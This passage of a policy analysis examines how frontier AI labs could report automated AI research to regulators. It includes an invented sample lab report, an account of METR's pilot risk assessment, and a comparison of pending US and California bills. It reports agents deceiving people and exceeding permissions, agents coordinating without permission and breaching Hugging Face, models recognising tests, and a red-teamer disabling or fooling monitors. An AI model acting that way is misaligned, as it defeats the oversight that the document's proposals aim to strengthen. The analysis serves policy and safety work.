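Computing is the hardest of these to fake, since labs already track it closely to control costs and plan large training runs. The figures also reveal a lot to competitors, and Chan and colleagues rate them as highly sensitive. They suggest that governments could combine companies' figures into industry totals. But there are only a handful of large labs, so each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn a good deal about the others. Reporting a broad range for each company would probably protect secrets better and be more informative.

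A share can also hide growth. If a lab triples its total computing and divides it as before, the agents' share stays the same even though they do much more research, so the regulator should also get the totals.

The review figure is the easiest to inflate, because companies can define a review differently. Chan and colleagues suggest a good remedy, in which a lab would take a random sample of AI-generated work and record what kind of review it had, which defects staff found, and whether they found them during review, afterwards, or only once the work was in use. These records would help show whether the review process misses serious defects, which would make it weak no matter how many changes it covers.

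A lab should report more than the average length of its unsupervised runs. Imagine 1,000 runs, of which 990 last five minutes and ten last three days. The median is five minutes, but the ten long runs account for 720 of the roughly 803 hours that agents spent working unsupervised, or about 90%. The lab should also report the longest runs and their share of total running time.

Research speed is the best candidate for publication, since Chan and colleagues consider efficiency results only slightly to moderately sensitive. They expect leading companies to be happy to share these results and lagging companies to be more reluctant. Requiring every company to publish a figure would therefore reveal the most about the lagging ones.

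Delaney and colleagues' confidential annex on insiders is the clearest case for secrecy. They are also concerned that a misbehaving AI system might read a published report. A detailed account of how a lab monitors its agents could end up in the next model's training data, so even a report with no commercial secrets may need some redactions.

### A sample report

The lab Thornbury AI and all the figures in its report are invented. The report covers both risk and speed for April to June 2027.

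| Item | Published | Added for the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One internal model, in use since 12 April, is more capable than anything Thornbury sells | Training computation; list of versions, including those without safety filters |
| Work | The model writes training code, produces training data and rates answers | Projects involved, and major decisions in which the model's advice was important |
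| Research speed | About 1.6 times the previous year's pace; plausible range 1.2 to 2 | Test scores, training records, and an estimate of the effect of extra chips |
| Computing used by internal agents | 25–50% of the total | 34%, up from 22% last quarter, with totals in chip-hours |
| Changes to training code | 10,000, up from 5,000 last quarter; people reviewed 62%, down from 81% | Time spent per review; a recheck of 300 changes found nine serious defects, seven of them in changes that only AI had reviewed |
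| Unsupervised runs | Median 40 minutes, longest 61 hours; runs of over a day make up 45% of running time | Full distribution, with the permissions agents had in the longest runs |
| Incidents | Three; in one, an agent reached the internet without permission | Dates, logs, how staff found out, and what they changed |
| Safeguards | Software monitors agents' commands and written reasoning | Monitors caught 88 of 100 staged attempts at sabotage; description of the 12 they missed |
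| Best argument against Thornbury's safety case | The model often recognises tests, so its good behaviour may not carry over to real work | Examples, and results from tests designed to look like real work |
| Insider threats | Left out | Separate annex on access, vetting and security violations |

The speed figure comes from compute efficiency, which tripled over the past year after doubling the year before (log 3 / log 2 ≈ 1.6). Thornbury gives a range because it can't say exactly how much of the gain came from larger training runs.

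The line on training code shows why a report should include totals. Last quarter, 950 of 5,000 changes (19%) went in without human review. This quarter it was 3,800 of 10,000 (38%), four times as many. A lab that gave only general descriptions could have accurately written in both quarters that people review most changes to the training code.

The regulator can also compare the changes people reviewed with those only AI reviewed. If the 300 rechecked changes were representative, the first group contained 186 changes and the second 114. Serious defects turned up in about 1% of the first group and 6% of the second. Nine defects are too few to estimate the difference precisely, but they would justify asking for a larger sample before Thornbury lets AI review more of the code.

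Most of this should take little effort to produce after the first report. Charnock and colleagues expect the main burden to be the initial setup, when a lab has to list its internal models and their uses. A lab that cannot easily produce such a list probably needs one for its own purposes.

### METR's look inside four companies

A regulator reading Thornbury's report would still have to rely on the company's own account. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the best example so far of an outsider checking what happens inside several labs. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which assessed the period from 16 February to 16 March.

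Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers). Each also provided non-public information on what its models could do, how it used and monitored them internally, and how fast it was making progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which of their non-public information METR could reveal, it wrote the public report.

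METR looked for the possibility of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It used the same three factors as Delaney and colleagues, who took them from METR's work:

- **Means.** Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was cheap to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth.
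- **Motive.** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or went beyond their permissions to finish the job, or to appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and it was possible to disable or fool it.

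METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment. It did not think they could have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had seriously tried to shut it down.

Some of the evidence on monitoring came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have detected the plan almost immediately. This was reassuring in early 2026 because the most capable models still had to reason in readable text to do hard tasks. It becomes less reassuring if models learn to do more of their planning without writing it down.

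METR also predicted that more robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months. It published the report on 19 May, a week after an OpenAI agent left the first message for other agents on an internal service. OpenAI had started those agents itself, so they do not exactly fit the definition of a rogue deployment, but they were soon coordinating without permission. The prediction was a good one, but the timing also shows how quickly an assessment goes out of date, since the evidence was two months old when the public saw it.

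The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. METR had less independence in some earlier projects, where companies could review and approve its evaluation reports.

The companies still had considerable power over the result. Any of them could have left the pilot without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether others joined and withdrew. A company with alarming results would have had the strongest reason to leave. Companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR stated that, apart from cases noted in the report, nothing they removed was important to its conclusions, but this was METR's own judgement.

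METR acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with the companies, so it objected only to fairly serious redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. As a result, the public learned that monitoring varied in quality but not which company's was worst. A regulator would want to know that first, and a company's own staff and customers might want to know it too.

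The pilot was also mainly a check on risk. The companies shared information on the pace of their progress, but METR's overall conclusion concerned what agents could do without permission. A separate exercise at Anthropic that autumn produced an outside estimate of research speed, but no other company has had one.

### What each kind of check can detect

Charnock and colleagues think that labs have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, because false statements leave a written record that regulators can use later. Chan and colleagues are more worried, because a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. The second view seems more realistic, since a written record deters lies only if somebody is likely to compare it with the facts, and a lab can mislead without writing anything false.

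An outside assessor such as METR is good at finding out what a model can do and how it behaves under pressure. Government testers can do this too. Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI and AISI access to non-public versions of their safeguards, and the testers found universal jailbreaks, methods of getting a model to answer almost any forbidden request. But testing a model reveals little about how a lab uses it. An assessor would need the company's records to check Thornbury's figure of 62%.

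An auditor can check the records by sampling the code changes, looking up who approved each one and how long it took, and recalculating the total. If half the approvals took less than ten seconds, the 62% means very little. Audits are much worse at catching recent problems. Illinois will require one a year, so a problem that starts just after an audit could go unnoticed for many months.

Officials working inside a lab could notice problems sooner. IFP proposes placing CAISI staff in frontier companies so that the government knows about major research projects, internal deployments and attitudes to risk. An official who attends planning meetings might hear, well before any report is due, that research has sped up. IFP recommends 184 staff and a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI as a whole.

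But officials who spend every day in a company may come to share its outlook, as many members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy came to share the outlook of the nuclear programme. IFP also proposes letting CAISI sign contracts with the labs to support their safety work, for example by subsidising computing for alignment teams. That could produce valuable research, but CAISI would then be judging projects it had helped to fund, so a different office should probably do the inspecting.

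Whistleblowers can reveal what the records leave out. An engineer knows whether colleagues read the code they approve and whether managers discouraged someone from writing up an incident. If an OpenAI employee had understood what the agents were doing in late May 2026 and had a safe way to report it, they could have alerted a regulator well before the attack on Hugging Face. The other checks probably would not have worked that quickly.

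Employees can only report what they notice, however, and few see enough of the company to know how fast its research is going overall. Automation may also weaken this check. Chan and colleagues point out that labs could need far fewer human researchers, and that those who remain may lose their detailed knowledge of the code. A project that once involved 50 people, any of whom might have objected, could then involve five people and several thousand agents.

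| Problem | Assessor who tests models | Annual auditor | Officials inside the lab | Whistleblower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model is more capable or less honest than the report suggests | Likely to find it | Unlikely | Possible, if they can run tests | Possible |
| Published figures do not match the records | Only if the lab shares its records | Likely to find it | Likely, with full access | Possible |
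| Human review has become a formality | Unlikely | Possible, from review times | Likely | Likely |
| Staff noticed an incident last week and did not report it | Unlikely | Only much later | Possible | The best chance |
| Agents did something that nobody noticed | Possible, if similar behaviour appears in tests | Possible, if the logs survive | Possible, if they search the logs | No chance |
| Research has sped up and the lab has not reported it | Possible, with data over time | Only if speed is within the audit's scope | Likely | Possible, but hard to quantify |

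These judgements assume that each person is competent and has the access they need. No single check covers every problem, but an annual audit combined with strong whistleblower protection would cover many of them at modest cost. The auditor can confirm figures that employees never see, and employees can report events that the auditor would learn about too late. Model testing is worth adding when a lab starts using a much more capable model internally.

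Auditors, assessors and officials depend on logs of what agents did, and whistleblowers need them to support their claims. These logs can be huge, and a lab may have good reasons to delete them, such as storage costs and privacy. A reporting law should therefore set a minimum period for keeping them, long enough for the next audit to be finished. For annual audits, that means at least a year plus the time the audit takes.

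## Which new rules are proposed, and what would each reveal?

Most of the current proposals date from June to December 2026. Some would mainly give outsiders information about automated AI research, while others would let a government limit that research. A regulator would also need information about the research to enforce those limits.

We can compare the proposals by assuming that each already applied in the example of the January model. A lab gives its researchers a new model on 15 January 2027, their work goes twice as fast, and the lab starts selling the model on 15 July. In reality, the bills will almost certainly come too late to apply that January. The present Congress ends on 3 January, and bills it hasn't passed lapse, so their sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control. A California bill from December 2026 would normally take effect in January 2028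 at the earliest.

### One federal law, with measurements for CAISI

OpenAI's June blueprint, which would let CAISI test models but not block them, is the mildest of the detailed plans. OpenAI would have companies publish reports on how they "responsibly track progress towards RSI", with redactions for security and trade secrets. Companies would also share measurements of that progress with CAISI, and CAISI-certified assessors would check them periodically. OpenAI wants "enforceable consequences" for companies that fail to report, but names no penalty.

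The blueprint sets no dates for the measurements. If CAISI asked for them every quarter, it could learn on 31 March that the lab's research had doubled in speed. If it asked once a year, it might first hear of the model when testing it shortly before the July release. The public would see whatever the lab had not redacted.

In a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology objects that a duty to track progress towards RSI cannot yet bind anyone, because there is no agreed way to measure it. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the methods with the companies it will be measuring. Khan points to a law Congress passed in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

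Khan is right about RSI as a whole, but simpler duties don't require an agreed definition of self-improvement. A lab can report when staff began using a model, or its results on a fixed set of tests compared with a year earlier.

Khan's point about redactions is harder to answer. The lab would both write the report and choose what to remove. OpenAI's proposed annual audit would check whether the lab had followed its own framework, not whether the report was complete. Khan suggests filing an unredacted copy with a regulator and appointing someone to settle disputes over what the public may see. A regulator with both versions of Anthropic's August report would have seen at once that "not yet by a factor of 2" meant a central estimate just below two.

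OpenAI probably has most to gain from the part of the plan that replaces state laws. Once the federal framework was in place, Congress would override state rules on the same risks, and the company would face one set of requirements instead of several. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI had working methods and certified assessors, the state laws would be gone with no working replacement yet.

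The override could also remove the main American reports that now come due before a release. OpenAI wants the federal law to build on the state laws, but its list of minimum requirements leaves out the confidential summaries of risk from internal use that those laws require. In the January example, the states could lose the summaries due on 31 March and 30 June. CAISI would get an equivalent only if Congress wrote one into the law.

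The blueprint's rule on incidents would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because it applies to "deployed models" and the main model in the attack was a research prototype. By September OpenAI wanted a wider rule. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls for prompt written notice to the victim when a model still in development gets past another organisation's security controls and materially accesses or damages its systems. Under this rule, Hugging Face would have been notified, but nobody outside OpenAI would have been told about the agents' message board, because it ran on OpenAI's own systems.

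Lehane also writes that OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation for its Astra model before broader internal use. An early notice would take little extra work for a company that already stops to run such a check, since it could send a regulator a page about the model when the model passes.

### Questions from Congress

Congress could also ask the labs directly. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, wants a joint select committee to take up automated AI research. A related idea has some support inside Congress. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won back the House. They won it back in November.

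If Congress gave it the usual powers, such a committee could subpoena a lab's records, question executives under oath and publish the answers. But no set event would require a lab to report to it, so it would learn about the January model only if somebody thought to ask the right company the right question. The law required a government agency to keep the old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy informed, and Congress would have to pass a new law to require the same of private companies. Democrats would also control the new committee, so Republicans have an obvious reason to distrust the idea unless they get equal seats.

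A bill introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would create a programme in the Energy Department to assess and monitor advanced AI systems. Developers would have to give the department any information it requested, and a company that deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department is used to handling dangerous secrets, though its own advisers criticised its record of sharing information with the public.

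Under this bill, the department could ask about the January model as soon as it suspected the model existed. The lab would not have to volunteer any information, and the fine would become a serious threat only as the July release approached.

The two senators pressed for a vote in September, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson responded to the general push for regulation by warning against smothering American innovation, and signalled that the House would not act before the midterm elections. Solender reports that President Trump went further and dismissed the urgency of federal rules. Legislation will still need Trump's signature after Democrats take over.

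### Federal tests that could stop a model

Anthropic wants the government to be able to veto deployments, a power OpenAI would not give it. Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, with an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Khan describes the plan as a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

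How early this would reveal the January model depends on whether internal use counts as deployment. If it does, the government would have to test the model before 15 January, but if only a release counts, it might first test the model in early summer. The aviation comparison somewhat supports the earlier date, because the FAA must approve test flights of an experimental aircraft before it certifies the finished design.

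Anthropic also has a commercial interest here, because it already does a lot of safety testing and a strict regime might cost it less than it would cost a newcomer. Khan says the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan would act as a tollbooth for start-ups trying to reach the frontier. That criticism applies at least as much to a plan with a veto.

Some members of Congress have made similar proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set tests for advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. As recently as September, Senate negotiators had wanted a bill that would both let the government block models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let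 Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Democrat Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who co-led the original version, has not formally joined the revised one. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam had pushed to add language on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face. This would help with internal models if it covered training and testing, since that is when OpenAI's agents got out.

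Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system under which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. As under FRONTIER, independent verification organisations would do the testing. In the January example, a lab that expected a two-month review would apply in mid-May, after its researchers had been using the model for four months. A lab that never released the model would apparently never have to apply.

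The SAFE AI Act would give the government much more access to the company. Under this discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. The regulator would therefore know about the January model before the researchers got it. It would not yet know about the doubling, because nobody can measure how much a model speeds up research until researchers have used it. But evaluators inside the lab could notice the speedup within weeks.

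The draft would also let CAISI require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Even a looser limit would require someone to measure how fast capabilities are growing. If CAISI capped growth at one and a half times the previous year's pace, it would need figures for both years to tell whether a lab had broken the rule.

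Hashim and colleagues welcome all three proposals but consider the timetable SAFE's biggest problem. Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after it passed, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. By then, a lab working at double speed would have done three years' research at its old pace. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but for most of those 18 months would not have the evaluators whose work might show that an order was necessary.

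The White House may get outsiders into the labs sooner, because its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. In the January example, an auditor would already be in place when the researchers got the model. Whether anyone else learned of the doubling would depend on whether the auditor's job included checking research speed and on whom the auditor reported to.

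### Monthly reports and speed limits in California

California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act is the proposal closest to a regular public report on automated research. State senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta introduced it on 7 December, the first day of the new legislative session. Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* presents it as a way to make safety keep up with innovation, and CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* refers to its "speed limits".

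Under a proposed California bill, leading developers would publish monthly reports on how much computing power they devote to safety and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. According to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, without naming them, and that the cost of the evaluators was undecided.

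Accounts of the bill's limits differ. In that first report, the bill would cap the share of computing that companies devote to recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services would adjust both limits every quarter. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), published a day later, describes powers the Office could use only after findings that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control. The Office could then limit research, restrict the use of AI to automate it, make companies devote part of their computing to reducing risk, or delay the internal deployment of new models.

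A conditional power is easier to justify than a standing cap, which applies whether or not anyone has shown a danger. But before the power can be used, somebody must establish that research is going too fast, and the published reports might not show that.

In the January example, the first monthly report would probably appear in February. Suppose the lab uses 60% of its computing to advance capabilities, 10% for safety and the rest to serve customers, both before and after its researchers get the new model. The model helps them choose better experiments and write more efficient code, so they get twice as much research out of the same chips, but the February report would look the same as the previous one.

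The cap would reveal more, because the lab would also have to work out what share of its computing went into self-improvement. That share would probably rise as agents took over more of the research. A waiting period could reveal that the model exists, if the Office had to know when the wait began. It would also slow the research. With an illustrative 60-day wait, the lab could not use the model to train others until 16 March.

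Companies would have a lot of room to argue over categories. Lehane writes that OpenAI is trying to build automated researchers that advance both deep learning and alignment, and an experiment by such a system could plausibly count as either safety or capabilities research. A cap on the share of computing used for self-improvement would also let the total amount grow. For example, a lab limited to 20% could double its computing for self-improvement if it doubled its stock of chips.

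The choice of regulator is another weakness, because the Office of Emergency Services would need to hire AI specialists or depend heavily on the outside evaluators to set limits on frontier research. Press accounts mention no penalty for a late or false report, so it is hard to say how much pressure the bill would put on a company that wanted to hide something.

The bill's supporters have their own interests. Bonta is suing OpenAI and says the company withheld details of its incidents, so mandatory reporting would make similar cases easier to bring. Two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, are also sponsors. Leonie Kessler, the Secure AI Project's policy director, calls the bill one of the strongest AI safety measures in the country, though praise from a sponsor is to be expected.

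The Assure Act, a separate proposal, could complement the reports. It would put third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend California's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. The state's public transparency reports are now due only when a model is released, so a rule that actually covered development could lead to disclosure of the January model months earlier. An auditor inside the lab might also notice the faster research that the computing figures did not show.

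### Letting rivals use the model

A law could make a lab share its internal model rather than describe it. Under the most radical version, a company could use a model for its own research only if it let researchers at rival companies use it too. None of the federal or California bills appears to include such a rule.

In the January example, rivals would get the model on 15 January. They could test what it does and whether it speeds up their own work, which would give much better evidence than the lab's own report. The lab could not build a long private lead, and it would find it difficult to hide a fault from hundreds of expert users.

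But the rule would spread the speed-up to other companies as well as reveal it. If the model doubled research speed at five companies instead of one, governments would have even less time to prepare. Applying the rule to a model with Mythos Preview's hacking skills would also be dangerous. And rivals could train their own models on the model's answers, so its developer would have less reason to build it.

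The public might not find out either, because rivals would benefit from the model and might agree to keep its results confidential. A narrower rule that gave access only to government testers and independent researchers who don't build frontier models would provide much of the same evidence without helping competitors catch up.

### Pauses and limits that need the same figures

Several politicians want to halt AI self-improvement, at least temporarily. Representative Ro Khanna plans to propose the Human Control Over AI Act, which would outlaw self-improving AI until the federal government has safeguards in place. The bill would also introduce criminal penalties, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). In California, state senator Jerry McNerney has introduced a measure to temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement. Another of his measures would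 require continuous human oversight by outside evaluators. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package also includes safety standards and emergency shutdown plans.

A ban like this depends on how it defines the banned research and on evidence about what happens inside the lab. OpenAI already maintains that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", because people supervise the research. The lab in the January example could say the same. If the ban covered only research without any human involvement, the lab could continue at double speed by keeping a few people in charge. A ban on any use of AI to improve AI could outlaw ordinary coding assistants.

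An enforceable pause would need a threshold somewhere in between, such as a maximum share of research that AI leads or a minimum share of changes that people review. Inspectors would need those figures from the lab, and logs to check them against. McNerney's outside evaluators could help provide these. Criminal penalties would make accurate figures even more important, but would also give executives more reason not to record anything that might incriminate them.

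The same problem affects limits that companies set together. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the suggested yardstick is perplexity, which is another way of expressing the pretraining loss that OpenAI and Anthropic already publish:

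perplexity = e^loss,

where the loss is the average per token, in natural logarithms. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, perplexity falls from about 7.4 to 6.7, so the model is less uncertain about each next word fragment.

A lab can calculate perplexity as soon as the first stage of training ends, so it could have reported the January model's figure before any researcher used the model. But the figure would not reveal that the model would double the speed of research. Like loss, perplexity does not reflect later training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raises a similar objection, and adds that the measure is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but the objection is sound. OpenAI would be proposing a limit on a measure it helped to choose.

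### The January model under each proposal

No proposal clearly requires a lab to publish the speed of its research. SAFE and OpenAI's blueprint would come closest to giving the government that figure, while Becker's bill would disclose the most to the public about the computing used for the research. Any of them could fill this gap by adding two items: the date a lab began using a model internally, and the pace of research compared with a year earlier.

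| Proposal | Status on 8 December 2026 | Trigger and recipient | Penalty or power | What would come to light in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Company proposal | Measurements to CAISI on dates still to be set; redacted reports to the public | Unspecified penalties; no power to block | The doubling, to CAISI, in March if reports are quarterly; otherwise perhaps not until July |
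| Joint select committee (Center for American Progress) | Think-tank proposal | Congress asks; it can publish the answers | Subpoenas, if Congress grants the power | The doubling, but only if the committee asks |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Lapses on 3 January unless passed | The Energy Department asks | At least $1 million a day for deploying without complying | Whatever the department asks about, most likely near the release |
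| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal | A deployment; government testers | Government can block or reverse the deployment | The model's abilities, by July, or by 15 January if internal use counts |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Revised House bill; lapses on 3 January unless passed | Evaluation by independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models | Probably the model's abilities before release |
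| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Senate bill; lapses on 3 January unless passed | Application for approval to release | No release without approval | The model's abilities, perhaps in May; nothing if the lab never releases it |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | Internal or external deployment; government evaluators | Government can block release, halt work and limit growth | The model's abilities before 15 January; the doubling within weeks, if evaluators look for it |
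| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (Becker) | Introduced in California on 7 December | Every month; the public | No penalty reported; the state could limit research or delay internal use | Computing figures from February, which may not show the doubling |
| Access for rivals' researchers | No known bill | Internal use; rival companies | Unspecified | The model's abilities on 15 January, to rivals; perhaps nothing to the public |

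## What could compulsory disclosure damage?

The date a lab began using a model and the pace of its research would be easy to add to any of these bills, but companies have serious reasons to resist mandatory reporting. Most of these reasons are objections to publication, which confidential reporting answers fairly well. Two are harder to answer because they apply to confidential reports too. A company may look less hard for problems it would have to report, and it may improve the reported figure without improving anything else.

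### Trade secrets

Compulsory disclosure could expose trade secrets. Elon Musk's company xAI has made this objection in a lawsuit against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes xAI's description of the law as a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime that hands competitors a roadmap". A report on research automation could do similar harm. If a lab spent a year finding out which research jobs its agents do reliably, a rival could read the results in the report and avoid repeating the work.

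Some facts would help a rival far more than others. Charnock and colleagues single out how a lab divides its computing power, where in training it uses its models, any entirely new use for them, and which family an internal model belongs to. Disclosing the family could reveal a new training run long before release. The start date of internal use and the overall pace of research are less useful to a rival because they reveal nothing about the method.

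A lab can protect the more sensitive facts with delay, ranges or redaction, but each has a weakness. Delay works only if rivals would soon have reached the same point anyway. With Chinese models perhaps 90 days behind, publishing a figure three months late would do a lab little competitive harm, but the figure would be useless as a warning unless a regulator received it at once. Ranges reveal more when a lab reports repeatedly. If the published share of computing used by agents moves from "25–50%" to "50–75%", rivals learn that it has just passed 50%. Redaction hides the most, but it lets a lab hide embarrassing facts along with valuable ones.

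xAI also argued that forced publication takes its property without compensation. The court found this claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, because xAI had to show that the information really qualified as a trade secret. A company with better evidence might win. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists, since the recipes were valuable secrets. A legislature should therefore avoid forcing labs to publish their methods, but the date and pace of research look much safer. Officials can still leak what they read, or take it with them to a job at a rival lab.

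### Would a report make rivals race?

Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the lab furthest ahead in automating its research can use that lead to get further ahead. A lab that learns a rival has doubled its speed then has good reason to hurry, perhaps by cutting safety tests. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman similarly found in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a mathematical model of competing AI teams, that the danger increased as the teams knew more about each other's capabilities.

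But secrecy can also make rivals hurry, because they may assume the worst. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed the launch sites, American intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at only 10 to 25. (The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway, so good information does not necessarily stop a race that already has money and political support behind it.)

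An example with invented numbers shows how both effects can be real. Lab B will finish its next model in nine months, including three months of safety tests, or in six months without them. Its rival, Lab A, will finish in eight months if its research has sped up and in twelve if it hasn't. Lab B values finishing first at 100 and finishing second at 40, and it puts the expected loss from skipping the tests at 20.

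If B skips the tests, it will certainly be first, which is worth 100 − 20 = 80. If it keeps them, it will be first only if A is slow. Let *q* be the chance, in B's view, that A is fast. Keeping the tests is then worth

100(1 − *q*) + 40*q* = 100 − 60*q*.

This exceeds 80 only when *q* is below one third. Now suppose a law makes A publish its true speed, and B's estimate of the odds was right.

| B's estimate of the chance that A is fast | Without a report | With an accurate report |
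|---|---|---|
| 20% | B always keeps the tests | B skips them when A is fast, 20% of the time |
| 50% | B always skips the tests | B skips them only when A is fast, 50% of the time |

In the first row disclosure creates a race, and in the second it prevents a race half the time. The effect therefore depends on what rivals already believe. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing figures that showed heavy automation, and staff were moving between labs, so most competitors probably suspected that the others had sped up. That resembles the second row, so publication would probably calm rivals at least as often as it alarmed them. But this is a guess about what a few executives believe, and nobody has good evidence on it.

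The effect also depends on how close the race is. If A were going to finish in four months, B could not win by skipping the tests and might as well run them. The example also assumes that the report is true and that only B reacts to it, but A might also hurry once it knows that B is reading its figures.

Charnock and colleagues would restrict sensitive computing figures to regulators or other trusted outsiders if publishing them might contribute to a race. Confidential reporting would avoid alarming rivals, but it would not reassure them either. Chinese labs could also read published American reports without publishing their own, so American companies would give away information and remain as worried about China as before.

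### Security

A thief who knows how a lab protects its model weights can plan around the safeguards. A list of the employees who may use the strongest model without its usual restrictions would also show a foreign intelligence service whom to bribe or threaten.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. Describing alignment practices seldom exposes a weak point, but describing safeguards requires more care. For example, a lab can safely publish that software monitors its agents' commands, but it should not publish that the monitor misses commands split across several files.

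Sending such details to a regulator creates a new target, since one office would hold information about the weaknesses of several labs. In January 2024, hackers got into a system at CISA, the federal government's cybersecurity agency. The system held security assessments and site plans that high-risk chemical plants had been legally required to submit. CISA warned the plants that the hackers might have seen these files, though it found no evidence that they had copied them.

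The better arrangement is to leave the most dangerous details at the lab, where an inspector can read them and report only the result, such as how many staged attacks the monitors caught. This removes most of the danger from written reports, but it requires inspectors, which the current state laws don't provide. A state office that receives full documents instead would need much better computer security than most small agencies have.

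### Looking less hard

A company that must report every serious problem it finds can avoid reporting problems by looking for them less. California's law may even encourage this, since a company that makes fewer assessments of its internal use has less to summarise. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that pressure to disclose could discourage labs from examining their own practices too closely.

A legal duty could also damage existing informal channels. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, some participants who had worked in government praised the labs' willingness to share information informally with agencies. Under a strict mandate, a company's lawyers might have more say over what its researchers tell officials. The mandate could also write today's questions into law when researchers would rather be asking new ones.

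Fear of punishment can discourage people from disclosing mistakes. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked American pilots to report their own mistakes, but many distrusted an agency that could also punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and removes the names. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system has received more than two million reports, but because it is voluntary, it is weak evidence of what a legal duty to disclose would do.

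Denmark offers a closer comparison. In 2001 it made it compulsory for air traffic controllers to report incidents, but kept the reports confidential and gave controllers who filed promptly protection from punishment. Nørbjerg (2003), in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*, found that reports rose from about 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the year after. This compares only two years, with no control group, and more reports do not prove that flying became safer. But air traffic can't have become 65 times more dangerous in a year, so controllers must have left many incidents unreported before the change.

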